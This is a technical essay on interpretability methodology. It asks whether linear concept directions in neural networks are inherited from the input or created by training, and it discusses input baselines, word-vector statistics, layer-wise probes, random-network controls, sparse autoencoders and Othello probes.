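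The best argument for the hypothesis, which doesn't depend on power iteration, is that the residual stream is a running sum, so a component along $v_{\text{in}}$ stays in it unless some update cancels it. Many useful concepts are also already linear at the start, such as brightness in pixels or gender in a trained embedding table. It would be strange if training always discarded such a direction and built another. Small updates make the direction even more likely to be preserved. If a block's average update is at most a tenth as long as the vector it acts on, the block's average Jacobian turns the direction by no more than about 6 degrees.

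But a direction can survive in the sum without remaining the concept's main direction. If a pair starts with a difference of length 1 along $v_{\text{in}}$, and later blocks add a difference of length 10 at right angles to it, the original signal is intact, but the cosine between the old and new directions is only about 0.1. A difference of means measured at the last layer would then come almost entirely from the network's own updates.

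The hypothesis is most plausible for a concept that a single word expresses, measured at that word's own position, because the word's embedding can supply a direction there and the residual connection carries it forward without a value matrix in between. It is much less plausible for sarcasm measured at a closing full stop, because the full stop has the same embedding in every sentence and often no other token is sarcastic by itself. For example, "What a lovely day" has the same words whether it is sincere or sarcastic, so the network can distinguish the two only by using earlier context.

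## Measuring what is there before the first layer

An input baseline shows how much of a later layer's probe score needs to be explained by the network's processing. If the same kind of linear probe reaches 90% on both the input and the later layer, the later layer's score is not evidence that the network made the concept linear.

A difference between average inputs is not enough to establish a concept direction, because almost any labelling produces such a difference. If someone sorts ten photographs into two groups by tossing a coin, the two average photographs will differ, but the difference won't help to classify an eleventh. In *Convergence of Spectral Principal Paths* (2025), the first version of their paper, Tian and colleagues define the direction in the raw input as the difference of class means. They also require that changing only the concept moves the input along this direction,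 which is a much stronger condition and needs a separate test.

### Running the same probe on the input

For an image, the probe's input is the list of pixel values. For text, the simplest version is a list of token counts, in which "the dog chased the cat" has a 2 for "the" and a 1 for each other word. Many researchers use a variant called TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. Static word vectors are further from the raw input. Methods such as GloVe and Word2Vec learn one fixed vector per word from a corpus, and the average of these vectors represents a whole text. One can average the model's own input embeddings in the same way.

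Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gives a detailed example of a fair comparison. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the years historical figures died. Barenholtz trained probes on static vectors for the same names, using the same training and test split.

Barenholtz's probes use ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. Regularizing them equally can require different penalties for different representations, because the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the data. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same predictions need weights 255 times smaller, so a fixed penalty has little effect. Barenholtz therefore uses the same procedure to select a penalty for every representation of the names, choosing among 29 values from 0.01 to 100,000 using only the training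 data.

Dimension matters too, because a probe with more coordinates can fit more. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates per layer, while the static vectors have 300. Barenholtz repeated the comparison after reducing each representation to its 300 directions of highest variance, again using only the training data. For latitude, this lowered Llama's $R^2$, the share of the variance that the predictions explain, from 0.88 to 0.86. Dimension therefore accounts for little of the model's advantage. But such a reduction can discard a concept with low variance. In the earlier example, where lighting had 90% of the variance, keeping only the top component would have removed the concept. Reporting scores with and without the reduction is safer, especially for pixels, since a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

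The input and the layer also need to be tested with the same classifier. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe for ten emotions in a language model scored 63.6% on layer 11 and 54.5% on the input embeddings. A simpler classifier, which assigns each text to the nearest class average, scored only 52.1% at the selected layer. Comparing that score with the linear probe's 54.5% on the input would wrongly suggest that the network had made emotions harder to decode.

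Some less obvious choices also favour the network. A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the best has had 32 chances to be lucky, whereas the baseline had one. Barenholtz avoids this by choosing the layer on a separate part of the training data. Word counts may also need more labelled examples than activations do. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text reached an AUROC of 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

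*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the probe's best score minus the score of the strongest baseline. The baselines include guessing the most common class, and classifiers that use the words of the question or features such as its length. It is hard to know in advance which baseline will be strongest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports, for example, that sequences of three to five characters worked better than whole words for recognising unsafe prompts.

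### What each baseline rules out

If a later layer clearly beats a baseline, we can reject one explanation of the layer's score. The table lists the explanations we can reject this way and some that remain possible.

| Input to the probe | Explanation that a clear gap rules out | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Most common class, text length | The classes are unequal in size or length | Particular words give the answer |
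| Pixels | A fixed weight for each pixel is enough | Simple features, such as edges, are enough |
| Token counts | The words in the training examples are enough | Words missing from the training examples are informative |
| Static word vectors, averaged | These vectors' context-free associations are enough | A larger corpus would give better word associations |
| The model's own input embeddings, averaged | The model's embedding table is enough | The network only has to combine the tokens of a name |

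A random-weight network is a separate control, because it tests the architecture instead of the input.

The pixel baseline is weak because it fails even on low-level features such as edges. In a two-pixel image, an edge is present if one pixel is bright and the other dark. This is exclusive-or again, so a pixel probe cannot detect edges in general, though a single hidden layer can. A poor pixel score therefore shows that some nonlinear processing is needed, but possibly very little.

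For text, token counts and averaged embeddings are more closely related than they look. If token $t$ occurs $c_t$ times in a text of $n$ tokens and has the embedding $e_t$, a probe with weights $w$ gives the score

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_t c_t e_t = \sum_t \frac{c_t}{n}\,(w \cdot e_t)$$

A linear probe on averaged embeddings is also a linear probe on the relative token counts, with the weight $w \cdot e_t$ for each token, so averaged embeddings can't make a concept linear if it wasn't already linear in those counts. They do help the probe generalise. If "grief" and "mourning" have similar vectors, a probe trained only on texts with "grief" can still classify a text about mourning. In the experiment with ten emotions, the embeddings scored 54.5% and TF-IDF scored 54.6%.

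### How word statistics produce parallel vectors

Static vectors can contain directions for concepts such as gender because the training corpus uses related words in related ways. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg with connecting Word2Vec to the factorization of a matrix of pointwise mutual information, or PMI. The PMI of two words is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. In an idealised model, the dot product of two word vectors equals their PMI:

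$$W_i \cdot W_\chi = \log \frac{P(i,\chi)}{P(i)\,P(\chi)} = \log P(\chi \mid i) - \log P(\chi)$$

Here $P(\chi \mid i)$ is the probability of finding the word $\chi$ near the word $i$. Subtracting the equation for "queen" from the one for "king" removes $P(\chi)$:

$$(W_{\text{king}} - W_{\text{queen}}) \cdot W_\chi = \log \frac{P(\chi \mid \text{king})}{P(\chi \mid \text{queen})}$$

The difference between the two word vectors therefore depends only on the ratios between their neighbours' frequencies. Suppose the neighbours of four words have these frequencies, per thousand:

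| Neighbour | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 20 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| she | 4 | 16 | 10 | 40 |
| crown | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The frequencies of "king" minus those of "queen" are (15, −12, 0), and those of "man" minus those of "woman" are (30, −30, 0). These vectors are not parallel, but the frequency ratios are 4, 1/4 and 1 for both pairs, so the differences in log frequency are (1.39, −1.39, 0) for both. If the ratios match for every neighbour, then $W_{\text{king}} - W_{\text{queen}}$ and $W_{\text{man}} - W_{\text{woman}}$ have the same dot product with every word vector. If the word vectors also span the space, the two differences are equal.

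Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why the ratios might match. They describe each word by a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and assume that each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. The attributes' effects on the probabilities then multiply, so the logarithms of those effects add. "King" and "queen" are both royal, so the effect of royalty cancels in their ratio and only the effect of gender remains. The ratio for "man" and "woman" leaves the same effect.

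Real words fit this model only approximately. In Wikipedia data, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from log co-occurrence completed more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios, as the model predicts. But analogies do not hold for all relations. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, reported to be 75% accurate on one analogy test, scored below 30% on a larger one.

The directions do not depend on the related words occurring together. Korchinski and colleagues set the co-occurrence of all the pairs in an analogy family, such as "king" and "queen", to zero, and accuracy barely changed. Their model has $2^d$ words for $d$ attributes, and the largest eigenvalues of the log co-occurrence matrix grow in proportion to $2^d$. Deleting the pairs changes the matrix by only about $2^{d/2}$. With 20 attributes, that is a change of about a thousand compared with a million. Thousands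 of other neighbours still determine the direction, such as "he" near "king" and "she" near "queen".

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to concepts with a continuous range. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. If it depended only on that time, each row of the co-occurrence matrix for the months would be the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines, and the two slowest waves place the months on a circle. The same calculation gives an open curve for historical years and slow waves across a map for places. A linear probe can then recover a date or a latitude by adding up several waves, the way a Fourier series approximates a straight line.

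These predictions agreed well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of large language models, although the proofs cover only word vectors. The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months, because words like "ski" still indicate the season. The static vector for "May" combines the month with the verb. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer in a language model. Corpus statistics can explain why the circle exists, but in this case the network had to process the context to complete it.

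### Frequency in the training corpus

The earlier finding that linear relations in language models are more common for frequent pairs comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For each relation, they fitted one linear map (a matrix plus a constant) from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the activation from which the model predicts the object. They tested the map by using it to edit the activation for, say, Miles Davis to try to make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

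This score correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together in the training data, and less strongly with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Merullo and colleagues found that the average score exceeded 0.9 above a threshold of 1,097 co-occurrences for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. (The paper's abstract swaps the rounded figures for GPT-J and OLMo-7B.) Common relations passed the threshold early in training, and their maps already worked well then.

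Recall does not always need a linear map. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%. Each star and its constellation occurred together about 21 times on average in the training set.

Whether frequency causes the linearity remains open, because Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. In the deletion experiments with word vectors, removing the direct co-occurrences left the geometry almost intact, which suggests that the count for a pair may partly reflect how much related text the corpus contains. Those experiments tested analogies in static vectors, so they do not contradict the result for language models. Merullo and colleagues also studied relations, each represented by a whole matrix, rather than concept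 directions, which are single vectors.

If frequency does explain the linearity, then the linearity comes from the corpus and not the individual input. An early version of OLMo and the finished model receive the same tokens in the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" and differ only in their weights, so any difference in linearity between them must come from training. Similarly, a probe that succeeds on static vectors shows that training on a corpus can produce the direction, but not that the direction exists in the raw tokens. Models trained with frozen embeddings can help answer the separate question of whether a language model needs to store such directions in its embedding table.

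### How close the baselines come to hidden states

Barenholtz's results for places and historical figures separate these origins unusually well. The table gives $R^2$ on about 7,000 held-out names of each kind.

| Representation of the name | Latitude / longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, input embedding of the last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 |
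| Llama-2-7B, input embeddings, averaged | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |

About half of the variance is linearly available before the first block, and processing adds 0.26 to 0.35, so both the embeddings and the network contribute to the final score. The baseline also depends on the position of the probe. Most names have several tokens, and the last one may be only a fragment of a word. For the year of death, its embedding gives a much lower baseline than the average of the token embeddings.

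Much of the remaining gap comes from working out who or what a name refers to. Barenholtz also used vectors for Wikipedia articles instead of words, so that Paris in France has a different vector from Paris in Texas. For names with an article vector, these vectors reached 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama. For the year of death, they reached 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama. This is good evidence that corpus associations are enough to produce most of the linear structure. But each article vector already represents the correct person or place, while Llama has to infer it from the name, so the result isn't evidence that the structure was in Llama's input.

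The high scores also depend on coarse information about location. A predictor given only each place's country would reach 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left one continent at a time out of the training data, the predictions for the missing continents were worse than guessing their average coordinates, for both GloVe and Llama. The "latitude direction" found by the probe may therefore mostly distinguish familiar countries from one another.

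The gap is smaller for pain. Tagliabue and colleagues found a direction in 25 language models that separates descriptions of pain from matched controls, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences, while an earlier baseline that counted keywords reached only 0.73. Comparing the models with the keyword baseline alone would therefore overstate what they add. But the static direction was much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, at 0.66 to 0.71, whereas the models' directions separated the two in every case.

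For some concepts, a classifier that sees only the words does as well as one trained on the network's hidden states, or better. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for TF-IDF on toxicity and jailbreaking, where slurs and stock phrases are strong cues, and a weaker result on sentiment, where phrases like "not bad" matter. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), TF-IDF scored 78.9 at grading the evidence for medical claims, higher than the hidden-state probes did. Adding hidden states to TF-IDF did not improve the score in any of 22 models, and the combined score was 5.6 points lower. A classifier can ignore features that don't help, so the drop probably comes from the difficulty of fitting many features rather than from the hidden states themselves.

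Results can also differ between concepts within one study, and an average over concepts would hide the difference. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares hidden-state probes with word counts on the steps of a model's written reasoning. The probes were better overall in all three models, but word counts were slightly better at recognising steps that break a problem into parts, because models use stock phrases for those steps.

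Barenholtz's four cases don't include truth, but the baseline could fail completely on a simple dataset of true and false sentences. "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" are true, while "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France" are false. The pattern is the same as for "good" and "not good", so a logistic-regression probe on the token counts would learn weights of zero and perform at chance. A probe on averaged embeddings of any kind would also fail, because it is also a probe on the counts. If a probe on a later layer classifies such sentences correctly, the network must have combined the city with the country.

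### When the wording carries the label

Researchers often build contrast pairs by telling a model to behave in two different ways. Tian and colleagues compare a vision-language model's descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge under an honest prompt and an untruthful one. The image is the same in both cases, so all of the initial contrast comes from the wording of the prompt.

Such pairs can create a nearly perfect concept direction in the input. Suppose the two prompts in each pair are identical except that one begins "Give an honest answer" and the other "Give an untruthful answer". Every pair then has the same difference in token counts, +1 for "honest" and −1 for "untruthful", so all the rows of the difference matrix are equal and the spectral gap is infinite. The abstraction is 1, and a probe on the counts classifies every prompt correctly. Honesty therefore scores as an ideal linear concept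 in the raw input, even though the probe detects only which instruction the prompt contains.

Later layers can have the same problem, because attention can carry information from the instruction to every word of the answer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how well the original token can be linearly decoded does not decline smoothly with depth, and that the influence of wording may persist even where the token is harder to decode. A probe in a deep layer may therefore still reflect the prompt's vocabulary.

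Tian and colleagues have some evidence that their honesty score measures more than the instruction. Within the untruthful answer, the score dropped sharply at false details, such as an exaggerated length for the bridge. A detector of the instruction alone might be expected to give similar scores throughout. But the instruction may have its strongest effect where the model has to invent something, which could also explain the drop. A better test would use cases where the answer doesn't match the instruction, such as when a model trying to be honest makes a mistake or a model ignores an instruction to lie. If the score follows the instruction in these cases, it does not measure the truth of the answer.

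A text's vocabulary can reveal an emotion even when the emotion's name is banned. A story about grief, for example, can mention funerals and tears without using the word "grief". In a study of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues asked for stories that never used the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Barenholtz tested static vectors on stories from an independent replication, written by another model under the same rule. The vectors still separated each of twelve emotions from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Claude's scores on these stories are unknown, so the result doesn't show how much Claude adds to what the vocabulary reveals. In a test on comments written by people, removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about 0.01.

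A more reliable remedy is to keep the words the same and change only how they combine. "The bridge holds 10 tonnes and the lorry weighs 20" describes a danger, but "The bridge holds 20 tonnes and the lorry weighs 10" does not. Both sentences contain exactly the same tokens, so any baseline that ignores word order must give them the same score. To apply this to honesty, one could tell the model to answer questions about animals truthfully and questions about plants falsely, then swap "truthfully" and "falsely" in half of the prompts. Each topic and each version of the instruction would then occur equally often with honest and dishonest answers, so a probe could not succeed by detecting either one alone. It might still detect which instruction applies to the question.

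Where exact balance is impossible, a test set with misleading words can still help. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict what capabilities a request needs, and a set of 220 requests whose surface cues point to the wrong answer. On these requests, probes of Llama 3.1 8B beat word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the type of capability. The probes also beat E5, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. That comparison helps judge the probes, but E5 is not an input baseline. It is itself a trained network, so it could have matched the probes even if the concept were absent from the input.

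Changing the dataset can expose the same weakness. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a TF-IDF classifier on synthetic conversations and tested it on other datasets, where it did significantly worse than a probe on the model's activations. The new datasets may use different words for the same kind of situation, so the gap could mean that the network represents the situation more abstractly. It could also mean that the classifier had learned patterns specific to the synthetic text. Training both methods on part of the new data would help separate these explanations. If the word-based classifier then caught up, that would show that the concept had been available in the words all along.

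## Probing each layer, with the controls that make the result readable

Researchers can fit the same kind of probe to the input, as a baseline, and to every layer, then plot held-out accuracy against depth. The curve shows where a concept becomes linearly decodable but not how, because accuracy can rise in the same way whether the network amplifies, re-encodes or creates a direction.

### Fitting one probe per layer

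Alain and Bengio introduced these layer-wise probes. One runs a dataset through the network once, saves the activations at each layer, and fits the probes to the saved values. With ResNet-50, reading saved activations was about 60 times faster than running the network again. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A low score therefore reflects the activations or the amount of data.

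Probing should start at layer zero, with the raw input and, for a language model, the input embeddings. Otherwise, a concept that a linear probe could already read there can appear to form in the first block.

The test set should consist of whole contexts that the probe has not seen, such as new topics, sentence templates or games. If 20 sentences share a template and 16 of them are in the training set, the probe can use the template's wording to classify the other four. An accuracy of 90% on 200 independent sentences has a standard error of about 2 points. But if the sentences come from ten templates, and all the sentences from one template succeed or fail together, the standard error is about 9 points, because there are effectively only ten observations. Resampling whole templates instead of sentences gives a confidence interval that accounts for this grouping. To compare two layers, one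 should resample the difference between their scores, because both probes are tested on the same sentences.

### Rising curves in image classifiers

In ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio found that the probe error fell at all but one of the sixteen residual additions. The exception was a rise from 0.76 to 0.77 where the network increases its number of channels. Separability also rose almost without interruption in Inception v3, another image classifier. They found this regularity surprising because the training loss directly favors separability only at the last layer.

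Part of the rise in probe accuracy in ResNet-50 may come from the probes themselves. To keep them small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, so each probe had one input per channel, and the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048 with depth. If they treated the input image the same way, the probe at layer zero had only three inputs, the average red, green and blue, and its error of 0.99 is a very weak baseline. But the channel count can't explain the whole rise, because the error falls from 0.77 to 0.51 over six successive residual additions that all have 1,024 channels.

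The classes in this experiment are also the ones that ResNet-50 learned to predict, so we should expect a link between training and their separability. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove such a link for networks with a single hidden layer. An update to the hidden layer improves training accuracy exactly when it makes that layer more linearly separable, provided the output weights are the best possible for the updated layer. No such guarantee exists for concepts outside the training objective, which include most of the concepts in this debate, such as honesty in a language model.

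A low probe score in the middle of a network does not prove that later layers had to create the concept, because the input may have reached those layers by another route. Alain and Bengio trained a 128-layer network on handwritten digits with a connection that bypassed the first 64 layers. The network learned the task, but probes found no useful signal passing through the bypassed layers. Someone who probed only the main path would see a sudden rise after layer 64, where the connection brought in the input.

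### Peaks in the middle of language models

Probe scores in language models often peak before the final layer. Lee and colleagues report that, for sentiment and toxicity, probing accuracy and the effect of steering are highest in the middle layers and then decline. Probe scores for dates and places level off about halfway through the network. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering for six behaviours and attitudes, including sycophancy and hallucination, worked best at layer 15.

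The existing proofs apply only to the last layer, which is awkward for the theory because the evidence for linear structure is clearest in the middle layers, and several of the best-known nonlinear representations are in the last layer. Lee and colleagues mention an explanation of why middle layers make better embeddings in general, but they consider it an open question why *linear* structure is clearer there. The last layers may keep only what helps to choose the next token and overwrite the rest.

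The peak matters to the question of origins mainly because overlooking it can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a probe scores 70% at the embeddings, 92% at layer 15 and 72% at the last layer. A researcher who compared only the first and last layers would conclude that the network had merely kept the direction.

### Three processes, one curve

Amplification doesn't change the accuracy of the best possible linear probe, but real probes are trained on limited data. In the earlier example, the concept was ±1 and an irrelevant lighting coordinate was ±3. Suppose the probe assigns each input to the nearer of two class averages, each computed from ten examples. By chance, the average lighting will differ a little between the two classes, and because lighting varies so much, this small difference causes many mistakes. The probe gets about 70% of new inputs right. After the layer that turns the activations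 into (±3, ±1), it gets all of them right. The accuracy curve rises by about 30 points because the layer rescaled two coordinates.

Re-encoding can produce a steeper rise. Suppose half the sentences in a dataset contain "guilty" and the other half "innocent", and the probe reads the activations at the closing full stop. The full stop has the same embedding in every sentence, so the probe's accuracy starts at 50%. It can reach 100% once attention has copied the verdict to the full stop, although a probe on the token counts of the whole sentence would score 100% from the input alone.

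With exclusive-or, a logistic-regression probe also goes from 50% to 100%, and this time the layer really has created the direction.

Two further measurements separate this last case from the others. One is an input baseline that covers the whole input and has plenty of training data. The other is transfer across contexts, where the probe is trained on one context and tested on another. For example, a probe trained on the "good" and "bad" phrases without "not" can learn that "good" is positive, and it then misclassifies every phrase with "not".

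| Process | Probe curve in the example | Whole-input baseline, ample data | Transfer between contexts at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 70% → 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Re-encoded | 50% → 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Created | 50% → 100% | 50% | 0% |

Transfer accuracy is 0% at the input because the concept's directions in the two contexts are opposite, even though the concept is perfectly linear within each context. A researcher who tested only within contexts would find 100% accuracy at layer zero and conclude that the direction was inherited. Transfer accuracy measures the same property as Yang and colleagues' abstraction score, which uses an angle. Neither transfer accuracy nor the baseline can distinguish amplification from re-encoding, because that requires following the direction itself.

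### Why random layers can help a probe

Random nonlinear layers can raise the probe's score above the input baseline, mainly because they give the probe more dimensions. A rise above that baseline is therefore not enough to show that training had an effect.

A counting theorem that Cover published in 1965 makes this precise. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position (in a plane, this means that no three lie on a line). Of all the ways to divide the points into two classes, a linear classifier with a threshold can separate the fraction

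$$2^{\,1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

A linear classifier can fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points in a plane, or 7/8, if no three of the points lie on a line. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot fit are exclusive-or and its reverse. In three dimensions, it can fit all 16 if the four points do not share a plane, so moving the corners out of their common plane makes exclusive-or linearly separable.

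One random ReLU unit can be enough to do this, without any training. The layer keeps the two original coordinates, as a residual connection would, and adds a third coordinate $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$. Before the ReLU, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the four points still lie in a plane. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ have opposite signs, the ReLU sets some of the values to zero and leaves others unchanged. This breaks the equality, and a linear probe can then perfectly decode a concept it could not decode before. With $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, the values at (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) are 0, 1, 0 and 2, and the two sums are 1 and 2. Random weights have opposite signs half of the time, so ten such units all fail less than once in a thousand tries.

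Zhang and colleagues use random matrix theory to show that a larger network is more likely to increase the linear separability of its hidden layers. In Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, the first ReLU produced the largest part of the improvement. But Wei and colleagues point out that an activation function can also mix points that the previous layer had kept apart, and their theorem lists conditions under which this does not happen.

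For the untrained control, one fits new probes at every layer of the random network and plots their performance on the same axes as the trained network's. The height of the trained curve above the untrained one is what training has added. It is better to repeat this with several random seeds, because a single set of random weights may give unusually good results.

The control's result also depends on which weights one randomises and how. Freshly initialised weights can differ greatly in size from trained ones, so one can instead draw random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. For a language model, one can also keep the trained embedding table and randomise only the blocks. If the concept's score persists, the trained table and random mixing are enough to explain it. If the score persists when the table is random too, the table did not need training either.

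### Labels with nothing to find

The untrained control tests the network, while a control task tests the probe by training it to predict meaningless labels. Wei and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang (2019) on the need to be careful about a probe's capacity, which is how much it can fit regardless of what the layer represents.

Capacity is a concern even for linear probes. By Cover's formula, a probe on a layer with 4,096 coordinates can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194 such points. Alain and Bengio cite a finding that very large models can fit random labels on ImageNet, and warn that probe measurements would be meaningless if the probes overfitted in this way.

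For a concept such as part of speech, one can build a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary a label of 0 or 1 and keeping that label wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be 1 and "run" always 0. The probe is trained on some sentences and tested on the same words in others, so it can succeed only by recognising individual words and remembering their labels.

Suppose the probe scores 95% on part of speech and 93% on the coin tosses at the embeddings, and 94% and 70% at layer 12. Memorising the vocabulary could explain almost the whole part-of-speech score at the embeddings, but much less of it at layer 12. The gap between the two scores has grown because individual words have become harder to recognise. Part of speech is no easier to decode than before, so one shouldn't report the wider gap as the emergence of a concept.

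Holding out whole words is a simpler way to serve a similar purpose. A probe cannot predict a coin-toss label for a word that was not in the training set, so the control score falls to 50% by design, and any higher score on the real task requires some regularity across words. The control task is most useful when the vocabulary is too small to hold words out.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

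Unlike a probe, which tests for a concept the researcher has chosen, a sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a short list of active features, and its decoder, which has one direction per feature, rebuilds the vector from that list. Researchers often take easily described features as evidence that the model has learned the corresponding concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this evidence with the untrained control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

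They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of those models. The first version had the original weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained token embeddings. A separate language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each sampled feature from the texts that activated it most. It then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in new texts were the ones that activated the feature.

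In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control, which gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred and so broke the link between a token and its direction. This suggests that the interpretable features come from each token having a consistent vector. A random embedding table still gives each token the same vector every time, so a direction for "trainers" or "papers" exists before any training, and the untrained model had features for exactly these words.

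Random layers can preserve such directions. If an activation is a sparse mixture $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and most entries of $z$ are zero, then a layer with weights $W$ produces $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ stays the same, so an autoencoder can find it again. By the definitions of the four verdicts, the random layer has re-encoded the token directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

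The trained models did differ from the randomised ones in how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured. The spread increased with depth in the trained models but tended to stay lower in the randomised ones, so their features remained close to single words. Some features in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had a good description, as one would expect of an abstract concept.

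The gap between trained and random models was larger in small Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies, on one-layer transformers and on chess, in which training made a clear difference. They suggest that chess differs because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, whereas many concepts in language are. They also do not claim that autoencoders on trained models find nothing of interest. On the origin of directions, their result shows only that an easily described feature in layer 20 may represent little more than a token's identity.

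In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a little from their random starting points. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

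These averages overstate how well the random versions perform. "A little" means a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which still allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. With the directions completely fixed, the share of variance the autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score dropped to about 0.6. But fixed directions matched the trained autoencoder at predicting concepts, with both scoring 0.70 at one sparsity setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, because with more than 70,000 to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept.

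In a synthetic test with 3,200 known directions, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them, although they reproduced 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. These results show that a good score does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the model's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders as such. Because their language models were fully trained, the results do not show whether the models' directions came from the input.

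### The board in an Othello network

In Othello, we know exactly what the input contains and what the network has to work out. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move changes the colour of any line of the opponent's discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, and the task was to predict a legal next move. The network never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

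Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, while probes with one hidden layer did well, so they concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise.

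The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong at eight successive points in the network.

| Point | Random network, colours, linear probe | Trained network, colours, linear probe | Random network, colours, nonlinear probe | Trained network, colours, nonlinear probe | Trained network, mine/yours, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
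| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

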